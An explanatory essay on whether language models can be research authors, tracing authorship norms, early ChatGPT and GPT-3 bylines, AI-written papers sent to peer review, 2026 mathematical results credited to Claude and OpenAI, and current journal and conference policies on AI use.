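# Language models as coauthors, and who answers for AI-assisted research

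## What does it mean to be the author of a research paper?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text, code and proofs on request. Researchers use these models to tidy their English, and increasingly to draft whole papers, prove theorems and run experiments. An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, to carry out several steps of a study without instructions for each one. Almost no journals will list either as an author, because they hold that an author must be able to answer for the work.

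Language models now help produce alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Who vouches for an alignment paper matters more than usual, because people use the results to decide how to supervise the models.

Authors can post a paper on a public server as a preprint, which no journal has yet reviewed. They can also submit it to a journal or, especially in computer science, to a conference, and many do both. An editor looks at the submission first and may reject it immediately, which researchers call desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it out for peer review, in which other specialists in the field read it, criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment and often do not check every line of a proof, so readers rely quite heavily on the named authors.

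### Credit and accountability

That list of names is the byline, and it has two functions. It gives credit, on which jobs, promotions, grants and prizes depend. It also makes the people named accountable, meaning they have a duty to answer questions about the work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, begins *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* with these two functions.

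Mathematicians describe their own custom similarly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, lists as one of the discipline's values that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies, gives a slightly stronger norm, that authors should also understand the argument and have verified it themselves.

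For most of the history of science, nobody had much reason to separate credit for a result from accountability for it. Whoever found a proof could usually explain it and answer questions about it. But suppose a student asks a language model for a proof, gets a correct one, and posts it under her own name. She gets credit for a discovery she did not make, and she is accountable for an argument she may be unable to defend. Naming the model as the author instead would arguably be more honest, but then a reader who finds a gap has nobody to ask. The dispute over AI authorship comes from this split. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) draw the fairly radical conclusion that a published result is no longer enough to establish who its author is, or how competent the named authors are.

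### Who counts as an author

ICMJE recommends four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

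The criteria on contribution and drafting concern what a person has done, while the one on accountability requires a promise about the future. A statistician who signs a paper today agrees to help if somebody finds an anomaly in the data five years from now, even in data she never touched. ICMJE expects her to know which coauthor is responsible for which part and to have confidence in their integrity, but not to be able to redo their work. A language model can produce an analysis and a draft, but ICMJE excludes chatbots because they can't meet the accountability criterion.

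The committee also anticipated that a senior researcher could keep a junior one off the byline by never showing her the draft, then pointing out that she had not helped to write it. Anyone who meets the contribution criterion must therefore get the chance to take part in drafting and approval. Journals do not enforce these rules, so everyone else largely takes the byline on trust. The authors decide among themselves who qualifies, and if they cannot agree, ICMJE wants their institution to investigate, not the editor.

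Not every field accepts the four criteria as they stand. The medical publisher BMJ applies all of them in *Authorship and contributorship*, but the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes growing concern that a single definition does not fit every discipline, since the contributions that research needs vary so much. A German guideline in Wissenschaftliche Integrität's *Order of authors in astroparticle physics, hadron physics, nuclear physics* joins its conditions with "or" where ICMJE uses "and". A researcher who helped to design the project, gathered or analysed the data, or drafted the manuscript can be an author if the contribution was genuine and identifiable, so someone who wrote none of the paper may still qualify. Much as under ICMJE's criteria, all the authors must agree on the final version, and they share responsibility for it unless the paper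 explicitly states otherwise.

### Acknowledgments and contributor roles

People who helped but do not qualify as authors go in the acknowledgments. ICMJE's examples include people who only raised money, supervised the research group in a general way, or edited the language. An acknowledgment gives a little credit and carries no duty to answer for the paper. Even so, ICMJE advises journals to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may assume that those people endorse the conclusions.

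A byline doesn't show who did what, so many journals add a contributor statement, usually based on the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT). The standards body NISO maintains the taxonomy, which became an American national standard in 2022. The fourteen roles in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it. A typical statement might record that one person wrote the software and another ran the experiments.

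The CRediT taxonomy is useful, but only for assigning credit. NISO warns that it is not a test of authorship. Funding acquisition, for example, is a CRediT role, although under the ICMJE criteria it does not by itself make anyone an author. Supervision and project administration cover responsibility for running the research, but none of the fourteen roles is a duty to answer for the finished paper. A language model could accurately be listed under several of them, such as software, formal analysis and original draft, and readers would be no closer to knowing whom to ask about an error. ICMJE adds that contributor statements leave open how much contribution, and of what quality, qualifies someone as an author.

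### Guests and ghosts

Bylines were unreliable long before language models. The ICMJE requires a byline to include everyone who meets its authorship criteria and no one else, but some bylines list people who don't meet them and others leave out people who do.

A guest author (or honorary author) is someone named as an author without having done the work to justify it. The standard case is the head of a laboratory whose name goes on every paper the laboratory publishes. The German guideline forbids this and adds that a leadership role alone does not justify authorship. Guest authorship is unfair to those who did the work, and it undermines accountability because the guest has promised to answer for a paper he may barely have read.

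A ghost author is someone who did enough to qualify as an author but is not named in the byline. The familiar example is a professional writer whom a drug company pays to draft a report that academics then sign. CSE mentions specialty writers, often paid, who frame a study and help to analyse it for submission. The person who shaped the argument doesn't have to answer questions about it, and readers never learn of the interest behind the text.

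Undisclosed use of AI resembles both guest and ghost authorship. A researcher who signs a model's proof without being able to follow it is roughly a guest author, and the model that wrote the proof is roughly a ghost author. The remedy for ordinary ghost authorship is to add the missing name. Naming a model corrects the credit but doesn't improve accountability, because it doesn't add anyone who can answer questions about the work.

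### When the author is an organisation

Experimental particle physics strains the idea of authorship in a different way. Research is done by large collaborations such as ATLAS, which built and runs one of the big detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. According to Wissenschaftliche Integrität, collaborations in this field range from a few tens of researchers to several thousand, who may work together for decades. They usually list every member as an author in alphabetical order, whether the member wrote the text, analysed the data or calibrated a detector. Because the order doesn't show what each physicist contributed, they have to explain their work separately when they apply for jobs.

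A group of that size often publishes as a corporate author, meaning that the collaboration's name appears in the byline in place of individual names, and the members are listed elsewhere. These collaborations have put a good deal of administrative work into making sure that accountability isn't lost among so many people.

ATLAS has a spokesperson who serves a fixed term, and it publishes the names and dates of its spokespersons back to 1992. Anyone with a question about the collaboration's 2012 paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson can find out that Fabiola Gianotti held the post from March 2009 to February 2013. People below the spokesperson are also named. In the 2000s, for example, the ATLAS Collaboration Board appointed a twelve-member publications committee for two-year terms, and the committee's web page gave its chair's email address. ATLAS also keeps an internal database, open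 to all members, of each member's contributions and every role they have held, and it has tightened its scrutiny of the author lists on the internal notes behind its publications.

Under a proposal published in CERN Courier, papers by a full collaboration would carry its name and a reference to the complete author list, while shorter notes would name only the people who had directly done the work. The spokesperson would still have to approve and submit each note, and reviewers from outside the experiment would read it.

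ICMJE asks for much the same in medicine, where large clinical trials also publish under group names. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, has to identify the group members who can take credit and responsibility as authors, and each of them files a disclosure form. A reader can therefore trace an organisation's name on a byline to specific people.

### A computer and a cat

Nonhuman authors have appeared in respectable journals before. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has listed his computer as a coauthor since the late 1980s, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name is Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1, the first machine he called by it. Zeilberger has moved the software to new hardware many times, and he regards the software as the part that persists.

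In *Shalosh B. Ekhad*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2019) analysed 78 publications with Ekhad as author or coauthor, and counted 32 articles with Zeilberger in peer-reviewed journals up to 2018. The computer has no human coauthor on some papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a two-page proof of Dixon's theorem from 1990 with Ekhad as the only author. The theorem shows, for example, that if you add the cubes of the binomial coefficients "2n choose n+k" for every k from −n to n, with signs alternating so that the middle term (k = 0) is positive, the total is (3n)!/(n!)³. For n = 1, that gives −1 + 8 − 1 = 6. Each identity of this type needed its own ingenious proof until Zeilberger and Herbert Wilf found algorithms that prove them automatically.

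Zeilberger told Quanta Magazine's *In Computers We Trust?* (2013) that he named his computer as a coauthor to state that computers should get credit "where credit is due". In *Joe Gallian's Interview with Doron Zeilberger* (2007), he complained that mathematicians often leave out or play down what the computer contributed. The mathematician David Bailey made a similar observation to Quanta Magazine and suggested that authors may do so to avoid friction with journals. It is unclear how literally to take the coauthorship, since Zeilberger also told Gallian that people who know him do not take him too seriously, and that whoever wants half has to claim the whole. He is still as outspoken in *Opinion 196* (2026), where he expects machines to do all nontrivial mathematics and accuses most editors of desk-rejecting papers after a glance at the abstract or the author's name.

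Listing Ekhad as an author never made it unclear who was accountable. The computer ran code that Zeilberger wrote, using methods he had helped to invent. A reader with doubts about a proof knew to contact him, and he could explain how the program worked. Someone who gets a proof from a commercial language model did not write the model and often cannot say why it took a particular step.

In 1975 Jack Hetherington, a physicist at Michigan State University, finished a paper on solid helium-3 for *Physical Review Letters*. He had written "we" throughout, although he was the only author, and the journal told him it would change every "we" to "I". He disliked that and did not want to rewrite the paper, so he added his cat Chester as second author, under the name F. D. C. Willard. The initials stood for *Felis domesticus* Chester, and Willard was the name of Chester's father. The paper passed peer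 review. Hetherington told the story in Physics Today's *Cat Tales Reveal Footnotes to History that Give One Pause* (1997), where he recalled that most colleagues enjoyed the joke, but that one who was an editor seemed less amused.

Hetherington had not set out to prove anything, but the episode shows that neither the journal nor its reviewers checked whether the second author existed. It did little harm, because Hetherington took responsibility for every line.

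Willard's other publication is the more awkward precedent. Some of Hetherington's collaborators were writing a popular account of the same physics for the French magazine *La Recherche*, but they quarrelled over how to present the ideas until none of them would sign it. They published it in 1980 with the cat as sole author.

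## What has happened to papers that language models wrote or signed?

Language models began to appear on bylines in 2022, at first on fairly minor papers. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) that at least four papers and preprints named a model as an author. Three named ChatGPT and one named GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), at least some of these credits were experiments to test the limits of authorship and make a point.

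### Four bylines from 2022

The oldest of the four credits went to GPT-3. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, asked it for a 500-word thesis about itself, with references, and was impressed enough by the result to turn it into an experiment. As she recounts in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, she and her adviser Steinn Steingrimsson prompted the model for an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They agreed to use at most its third attempt and not to edit the text or pick out the best parts. They chose this topic because a model's mistakes about itself would do little harm. GPT-3 took two hours, and in June 2022 the pair posted *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* on the French preprint server HAL, with the model as first author.

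They also sent it to a journal, whose submission form required a surname for the first author. Osmanovic Thunström entered "None" and gave her own and her adviser's contact details. The form then asked whether all the authors consented to publication. She asked GPT-3, which answered yes, and she ticked the box. GPT-3 also stated that it had no conflicts of interest.

That journal rejected the paper after review. Osmanovic Thunström told Stokel-Walker that a second journal accepted it after she rewrote it, with GPT-3 still an author. She and Steingrimsson later published a case study in which they took GPT-3 through the ICMJE criteria one at a time, using a short review of sleep deprivation that it had written. When they asked whether it agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, its reply was yes, although six of the review's references seem to have been made up. After the case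 study was accepted, the publisher, Springer Nature, had them take the model's name off the byline. They asked GPT-3 about that too, and its reply raised no objection.

Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, listed ChatGPT as the first author of a short article in the journal *Oncoscience*. He had asked it to argue for taking the drug rapamycin, which extends life in some animals, along the lines of Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that believing in God is the safer bet. ChatGPT's reply made up most of the article. When he asked it about coauthorship, it gave several reasons why it should not be an author. He included it anyway to set a precedent, after checking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had no objection. Zhavoronkov told Stokel-Walker that the journal had sent the article for peer review at his request. The journal did not comment.

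GPT-3 lost its author credit even though it had agreed to be an author, and ChatGPT was credited even though it declined. Neither model's answer seems to have made a difference, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy the ICMJE's accountability criterion by asking the model to agree.

In the other two cases, the model was removed from the author list. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, gave ChatGPT 305 sample questions from the US medical licensing exams and found that it scored at or near the pass mark. The preprint listed ChatGPT as the third of twelve authors, with OpenAI as its affiliation. The version in *PLOS Digital Health*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), has eleven authors, all human. They thank three people in the acknowledgments for discussions and technical help, but do not mention ChatGPT there.

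Yet Tiffany Kung, the first author, said in the publisher's press release that ChatGPT had "contributed substantially to the writing". In Medical Xpress' *ChatGPT can (almost) pass the US Medical Licensing Exam* (2023), she described how the team had used it much like a colleague, asking it to simplify drafts and offer counterpoints. Someone who reads only the journal article learns that ChatGPT took the exam, but not that it helped write the paper. Correcting the byline therefore made it less accurate for readers about who wrote the text.

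The change at least left only authors who can answer questions about the paper, which ChatGPT could not usefully do. In the journal version, for instance, the team gives the number of exam questions as 350, but the totals for the three exams add up to 343. A reader can ask Victor Tseng, the corresponding author, about the difference.

*Nurse Education in Practice* handled the same problem better. O'Connor's editorial *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* (2022) listed ChatGPT as her coauthor. The journal's editor-in-chief, Roger Watson, told Stokel-Walker that the credit was an oversight on his part, because editorials go through a different management system from research papers. O'Connor's *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"* (2023), published in February, moved ChatGPT from the byline to an acknowledgment of its "substantial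 contribution to the writing", and O'Connor took full responsibility for the content. The correction gives readers a fair account of who did what and a person to ask. iLovePhD, whose *Correction* (2023) reproduces the wording, had announced in March that Elsevier was breaking new ground by listing ChatGPT as an author, six weeks after the publisher had corrected the byline.

Other journals soon had to do the same. Later in 2023, the medical journal *Critical Care* published *Correction to: Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?* (Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli, 2023), which changed the article's byline to three human names because language models did not meet the publisher's criteria for authorship.

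### What editors said at the time

Most of the editors and publishers whom Stokel-Walker interviewed objected to AI authors on grounds of accountability. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, said that authorship carries accountability that cannot apply to language models, and asked authors to document any use of them in the methods or acknowledgments. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, would not allow an AI author either, and added that using a model's text without proper citation could count as plagiarism. Sabina Alam of the publisher Taylor & Francis, which had not yet received a paper with ChatGPT as coauthor, was reviewing the policy but agreed that authors are responsible for the validity of their work.

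Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office, speaking for himself, thought that a tool like ChatGPT might well make a significant scholarly contribution, but that a coauthor must also be able to agree to the role and take responsibility for at least its own part. Steinn Sigurdsson is the scientific director of arXiv, the preprint server that most physicists and mathematicians use. He objected that whoever submits a paper there accepts terms of use and grants a right to distribute it, and software cannot consent to either.

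Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, the server that had posted the Kung preprint, wanted to distinguish the writer of a document, which ChatGPT could arguably be, from the formal role of author, which carries legal responsibility and can only be held by a person. He said people had sneaked pets and fictional characters onto bylines before, and he thought the problem called for checking submissions rather than a new policy.

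Publishers nevertheless wrote policies on chatbot authorship quickly. The Scholarly Kitchen complained that few researchers wanted to share credit with a chatbot, and that many more wanted to know whether they could use one to develop and write their papers.

### The joke that people cited

In June 2025 Alex Lawsen posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) on arXiv as a reply to a paper by Apple researchers. The first version listed "C. Opus" as first author, affiliated with Anthropic, whose strongest model at the time was Claude Opus. The second version lists only Lawsen. He explains in a footnote that he thinks Claude contributed enough to be first author, but that arXiv's rules don't allow it. He also writes there that he supplied the general idea, ran the experiments, gave feedback and spotted one of the key mistakes in the Apple paper. In the acknowledgments he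 thanks Claude for the bulk of the writing.

The Apple researchers had given language models puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to zero past a certain size, which they took as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *N* disks between pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

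The reply's main objection was that the models had run out of tokens, the words or fragments of words in which they write. A model can produce only a limited number, typically 64,000 at the time. The first version of the reply assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which takes about 5 × (2^*N*)² tokens and reaches the limit at six or seven disks. This explanation looked fairly good, because most models had failed before nine disks.

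But the calculation was wrong. Commenters pointed out that the models go straight to the final list, which takes about 10 × (2^*N* − 1) tokens at ten tokens per move. Twelve disks then need about 41,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, so most models had failed well before they ran out of room. The second version corrects the calculation but keeps the conclusion, based on the much weaker argument that models choose to stop early. Its evidence is a model's output, from someone else's replication, saying that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The first version had also stated that each move takes five tokens, while using ten in its formulas.

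Lawsen's footnotes trace the false assumption to a person who had commented on a draft before publication, and record that Claude's own draft had assumed the slower growth. The paper's best point also came from a person, Lawsen, who noticed that the Apple researchers had marked models as failing for not solving versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of characters have to cross in a small boat, which is impossible with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three. Readers could not have learned any of this from the original byline, and know it only because Lawsen later wrote it down.

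Lawsen also reported that several models did very well on fifteen disks when he asked them to write a short program that prints the solution, rather than list all 32,767 moves. He said he had run too few trials for a strong statistical result.

The reply went viral, and Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as an obvious joke. The Decoder quotes him as finding the attention "kind of scary". In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen described hearing from a researcher in the field who regularly has to review conference submissions of about the same quality. His satire was apparently indistinguishable from work that people were trying to pass off as serious. Kellogg thought the reply had found real problems with Apple's paper, including the impossible puzzle, and he seems to be right.

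By 21 June someone had written *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Its abstract, reprinted in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), calls the joke paper a "compelling critique" and cites it as "Opus and Lawsen (2025)", so Claude remained first author in at least one citation.

### Papers that went to reviewers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wanted to know whether a paper with no human writing could pass peer review. It worked with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia to build The AI Scientist, an AI research agent that turns a broad topic into a finished manuscript on machine learning.

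*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. It generates ideas with hypotheses and experimental plans, searches the literature, and discards any idea too close to existing work. It then writes code, runs the experiments and takes notes on each result, trying many variations and carrying the best forward. Next it fills in a conference template section by section and searches a database of papers for related work in 20 rounds, justifying every citation in writing. Finally, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the manuscript.

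The company submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with permission from the conference, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for papers on negative results and the limits of current methods. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. The review was double-blind, so they didn't see authors' names.

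Two of the three papers fell short of acceptance. The third reported that adding a penalty during training had failed to make neural networks better at combining what they have learned. Its reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as arranged with the organisers beforehand, because researchers had not yet decided whether such papers should be published alongside human ones. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

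This was a real but modest result. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the company's own researchers reviewed the three papers and would not have accepted any of them for the main conference. They found citation errors that they called embarrassing. One paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues add other common failures, such as naive ideas, code that does not implement the paper's idea, and the same figure printed twice.

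People also made more of the choices than the phrase "fully AI-generated" suggests. Sakana AI's announcement says that people gave the system a topic and picked the best three papers at the end. Lu and colleagues say they also selected the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code ran and matched the idea. They argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, among others and at greater cost. That is a fair claim about who wrote the text, but one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system produces an acceptable paper, because nobody sent the rest to reviewers.

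The evidence that the system is improving comes mostly from the Automated Reviewer, whose scores rise with newer underlying models. On papers from 2025 it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of its accuracy on papers the conference accepted and its accuracy on papers the conference rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment also scored 66%, but they accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected, while the program accepted 52%. A lenient reviewer can still tell better papers from worse ones, so the upward trend may well be real, but I would put less weight on the program's rating of recent papers as close to workshop standard.

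Sakana AI's announcement describes a similar test by another group, which had papers accepted to ICLR's Tiny Papers track at about the same time. By Sakana AI's account, people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and fixed the citations, and the reviewers on average recommended rejection.

*Nature* published the study of The AI Scientist in March 2026, three years after the journal's editor-in-chief had ruled out AI authors. The byline lists eight people, three of them as corresponding authors. The supplementary material includes the manuscript that the system wrote, so readers can examine it and put questions about it to the corresponding authors.

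The Agents4Science conference, held in October 2025, required every paper to list an AI system as first author, the position that normally brings the most credit. People could be coauthors.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, language models began to produce results that mathematicians cared about for their own sake, and the people who released those results differed widely in whom they listed as authors.

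Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, put Claude's name in the title of a paper. He had spent weeks on an open problem for the book, about dividing the connections of a network into cycles, when Claude Opus 4.6 found a solution in about an hour. Schiele (2026), in *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, recounts that the session had to restart after errors, that Claude needed reminding to record its progress, and that it got stuck trying another route after finding the solution. Knuth then proved that the solution works and worked out that there are exactly 760 solutions of the same general kind.

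Knuth titled the paper *Claude's Cycles* and signed it himself. In it he calls Claude's plan "quite admirable" and ends with "Hats off to Claude!" He had been more skeptical in 2023, when he put twenty questions to ChatGPT and concluded that such systems were studying how to fake it. Readers get nearly everything they might want from a byline from this arrangement, because they can see which idea came from Claude, and Knuth wrote the proof and can defend it.

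OpenAI took another course in May, when one of its internal models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that it can grow at least as fast as *n* to some fixed power above 1. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result, giving an explicit value for the power, in a paper under his name alone.

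The only author on OpenAI's paper is "OpenAI". In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that his co-blogger had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people who worked at the end of the process. Fortnow agreed about this paper and compared it to the ATLAS paper on the Higgs boson.

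The comparison with the ATLAS paper, which lists nearly three thousand authors at the end, mostly counts against OpenAI. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI formally published the result, it should list everyone who had worked on the model and include at least one corresponding author. With only "OpenAI" listed, a reader knows which company to ask but not which person. One anonymous commenter on the post attributed the missing names to marketing.

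Fortnow would also treat a model as a tool once the public can use it. An outside mathematician who solved a problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, would have to disclose the help but would not have to include OpenAI on the byline. On this view, two identical proofs could need different bylines, depending on whether the company had released the model.

Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of Erdős's conjecture, with a weaker bound than Sawin's, and another commenter noticed that this one had Claude as an author. Then, in August, the company presented a more substantial result as "Claude's paper." It concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this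 for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of who did what. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude found a way to combine recent work by several number theorists with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In outline, it built a mathematical object in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones, then used an inequality about the object's size to get the new bound.

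Claude then searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked it and wrote a shorter version of the proof for experts. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

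None of the people involved clearly meets the ICMJE's definition of an author. Sumner started the work but left the mathematical choices to the model, and Alpöge and Furman joined once there was a proof to study. Crediting the paper to Claude alone is probably most accurate, but anyone who doubts a step would still do better to write to Alpöge or Furman, whom Anthropic names in its announcement.

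On 13 August Anthropic replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer and add historical context. Accountable authors also correct and clarify their papers after release, and a model can evidently do some of that work. But the company that runs the model decides whether the revision happens and whether readers see it.

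## What do journals, preprint servers and conferences now require?

Anthropic itself released Claude's paper on the zeta function, so no journal editor had to approve it. Researchers who publish in journals or at conferences must follow the venue's rules, and many of these venues rewrote their rules on AI in 2026. *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (The Publication Plan, 2026) lists a new section on AI among the year's key changes to the ICMJE recommendations. Elsevier and the JAMA Network updated their policies in August, and Oxford University Press and Springer Nature both announced new ones on 10 September. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that Oxford acted after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose their use of AI.

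The rules cover whether a model can be an author, what people may use one for, what they must disclose and where, and what happens if they don't comply. Almost all venues agree that a model cannot be an author, but they agree on little else.

### Near-agreement on the byline

COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, advises journals on good practice and misconduct. Its position, adopted in February 2023, is that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE adds that a model is not a legal entity and so can neither declare whether it has a conflict of interest nor manage a copyright agreement. By that standard, GPT-3's statement in 2022 that it had no conflicts of interest was worthless. The position also makes authors liable for any breach of publication ethics, even in the parts that a tool produced, as quoted in Oklahoma State University Library's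 *Publisher Policies*.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* likewise excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be held accountable, as the editors of *Nature* and *Science* had done by January 2023. UKSG (2023) reports that arXiv adopted the same rule at the end of that month. The computing society ACM forbids AI authorship "under any conditions", as quoted in the compilation *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*. Agents4Science is still the exception, since it requires AI first authors.

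Venues differ more in what they require of human authors. arXiv reminds authors that each of them is fully responsible for everything in the paper, whatever tool produced it. If one author pastes in invented references, the paper's statistician is as responsible for them as the author who added them. ICMJE's requirement is lighter, since it expects coauthors only to make sure that someone resolves any questions about the parts they did not do.

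ICLR and ICML also differ on papers that a model produced entirely on its own. ICLR considered this extreme case in its 2026 policy and still required a human author "for accountability". Much like a guest author, that person would be signing research they had not done. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* reserves the byline for exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research, so nobody could sign a paper to which no person had contributed significantly. ICML does not accept a model as an author either. Its rules therefore arguably exclude such a paper, which ICLR could have accepted with a person's name on it.

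Some venues extend the ban to reference lists. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to cite AI as an author, as does the Royal Society. This rule is sensible for a chatbot's answer, which may be wrong and which readers usually cannot look up. It works badly for mathematics in 2026. A mathematician who builds on Claude's result about the zeta function and submits to a Royal Society journal has to cite the result, but the rule forbids the obvious citation, to Claude.

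### What authors may use a model for

The big machine-learning conferences are the most permissive. They matter here because a good deal of alignment research appears at them, though some appears only on forums with their own norms. ICML allowed authors to use language models for both writing and research at its 2026 conference, provided they took full responsibility for the content. Its 2023 call for papers, quoted by The Decoder, had prohibited text from a language model unless the text was part of the experiments.

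ICML has not updated all of its rules to match this reversal. Its ethics rules still require that the submitted paper be "entirely written by the authors", which, read literally, forbids what the call for papers allows. The requirement appears under a heading about originality and citations, so it is probably aimed at plagiarism, but an author who had a model draft the introduction has to guess whether it applies.

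NeurIPS (2026) welcomes any tool for preparing and writing a paper, as long as the authors make sure the content is correct and original. ICLR also has no general ban on such tools.

Large publishers are nearly as permissive about AI-assisted writing but more cautious about evidence. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier's authors may use AI to summarise literature, look for research gaps, generate ideas and organise the text, but must then edit the output so that the paper reflects their own analysis and interpretation. The rules for images are stricter. Authors may use a model to help draw a flow chart, or to help plot data if the plot comes directly from the data and they report a reproducible method. They must not use one to create or alter a microscope image or a patient's scan to show data they never collected.

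Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk. According to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026), improving language and cleaning data carry relatively limited risk. Suggesting methods, finding patterns in data and helping to interpret results need more oversight and transparency, and authors may not use AI to generate conclusions. The distinction between helping to interpret results and generating conclusions looks hard to apply, because a researcher who asks a model what her results mean will usually get a conclusion. She can comply by considering it and then writing her own, but an editor could not easily tell whether she did.

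As of May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* similarly let a model contribute text, but required every statement about hypotheses, interpretations, results and conclusions to represent the authors' own ideas. Like the others, PLOS doesn't accept AI authors, according to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy* by the manuscript-checking company Manusights.

The Royal Society, which publishes journals across the sciences, is much stricter. Its *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* lets authors use a model in writing only to improve readability and language. They may also use one like a search engine, for example to find a suitable statistical technique, and predict protein structures with AI. But AI must not replace the researcher in producing insights, analysing and interpreting data, or drawing conclusions.

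The American Physical Society has also loosened its policy, according to Knowledgespeak. It used to let authors use AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing, but in June 2026 it adopted a framework that allows wider use.

### A journal that wants human arguments

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* took the opposite approach in October. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarise other people's work. It also discourages them from using AI to make a manuscript more readable, the main use the Royal Society allows. The more AI has shaped a paper in these ways, the more likely the editors are to desk-reject it. Authors may still use AI to draw up an early reading list. The editors may also accept AI use in papers about AI,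 or for code that builds a formal model.

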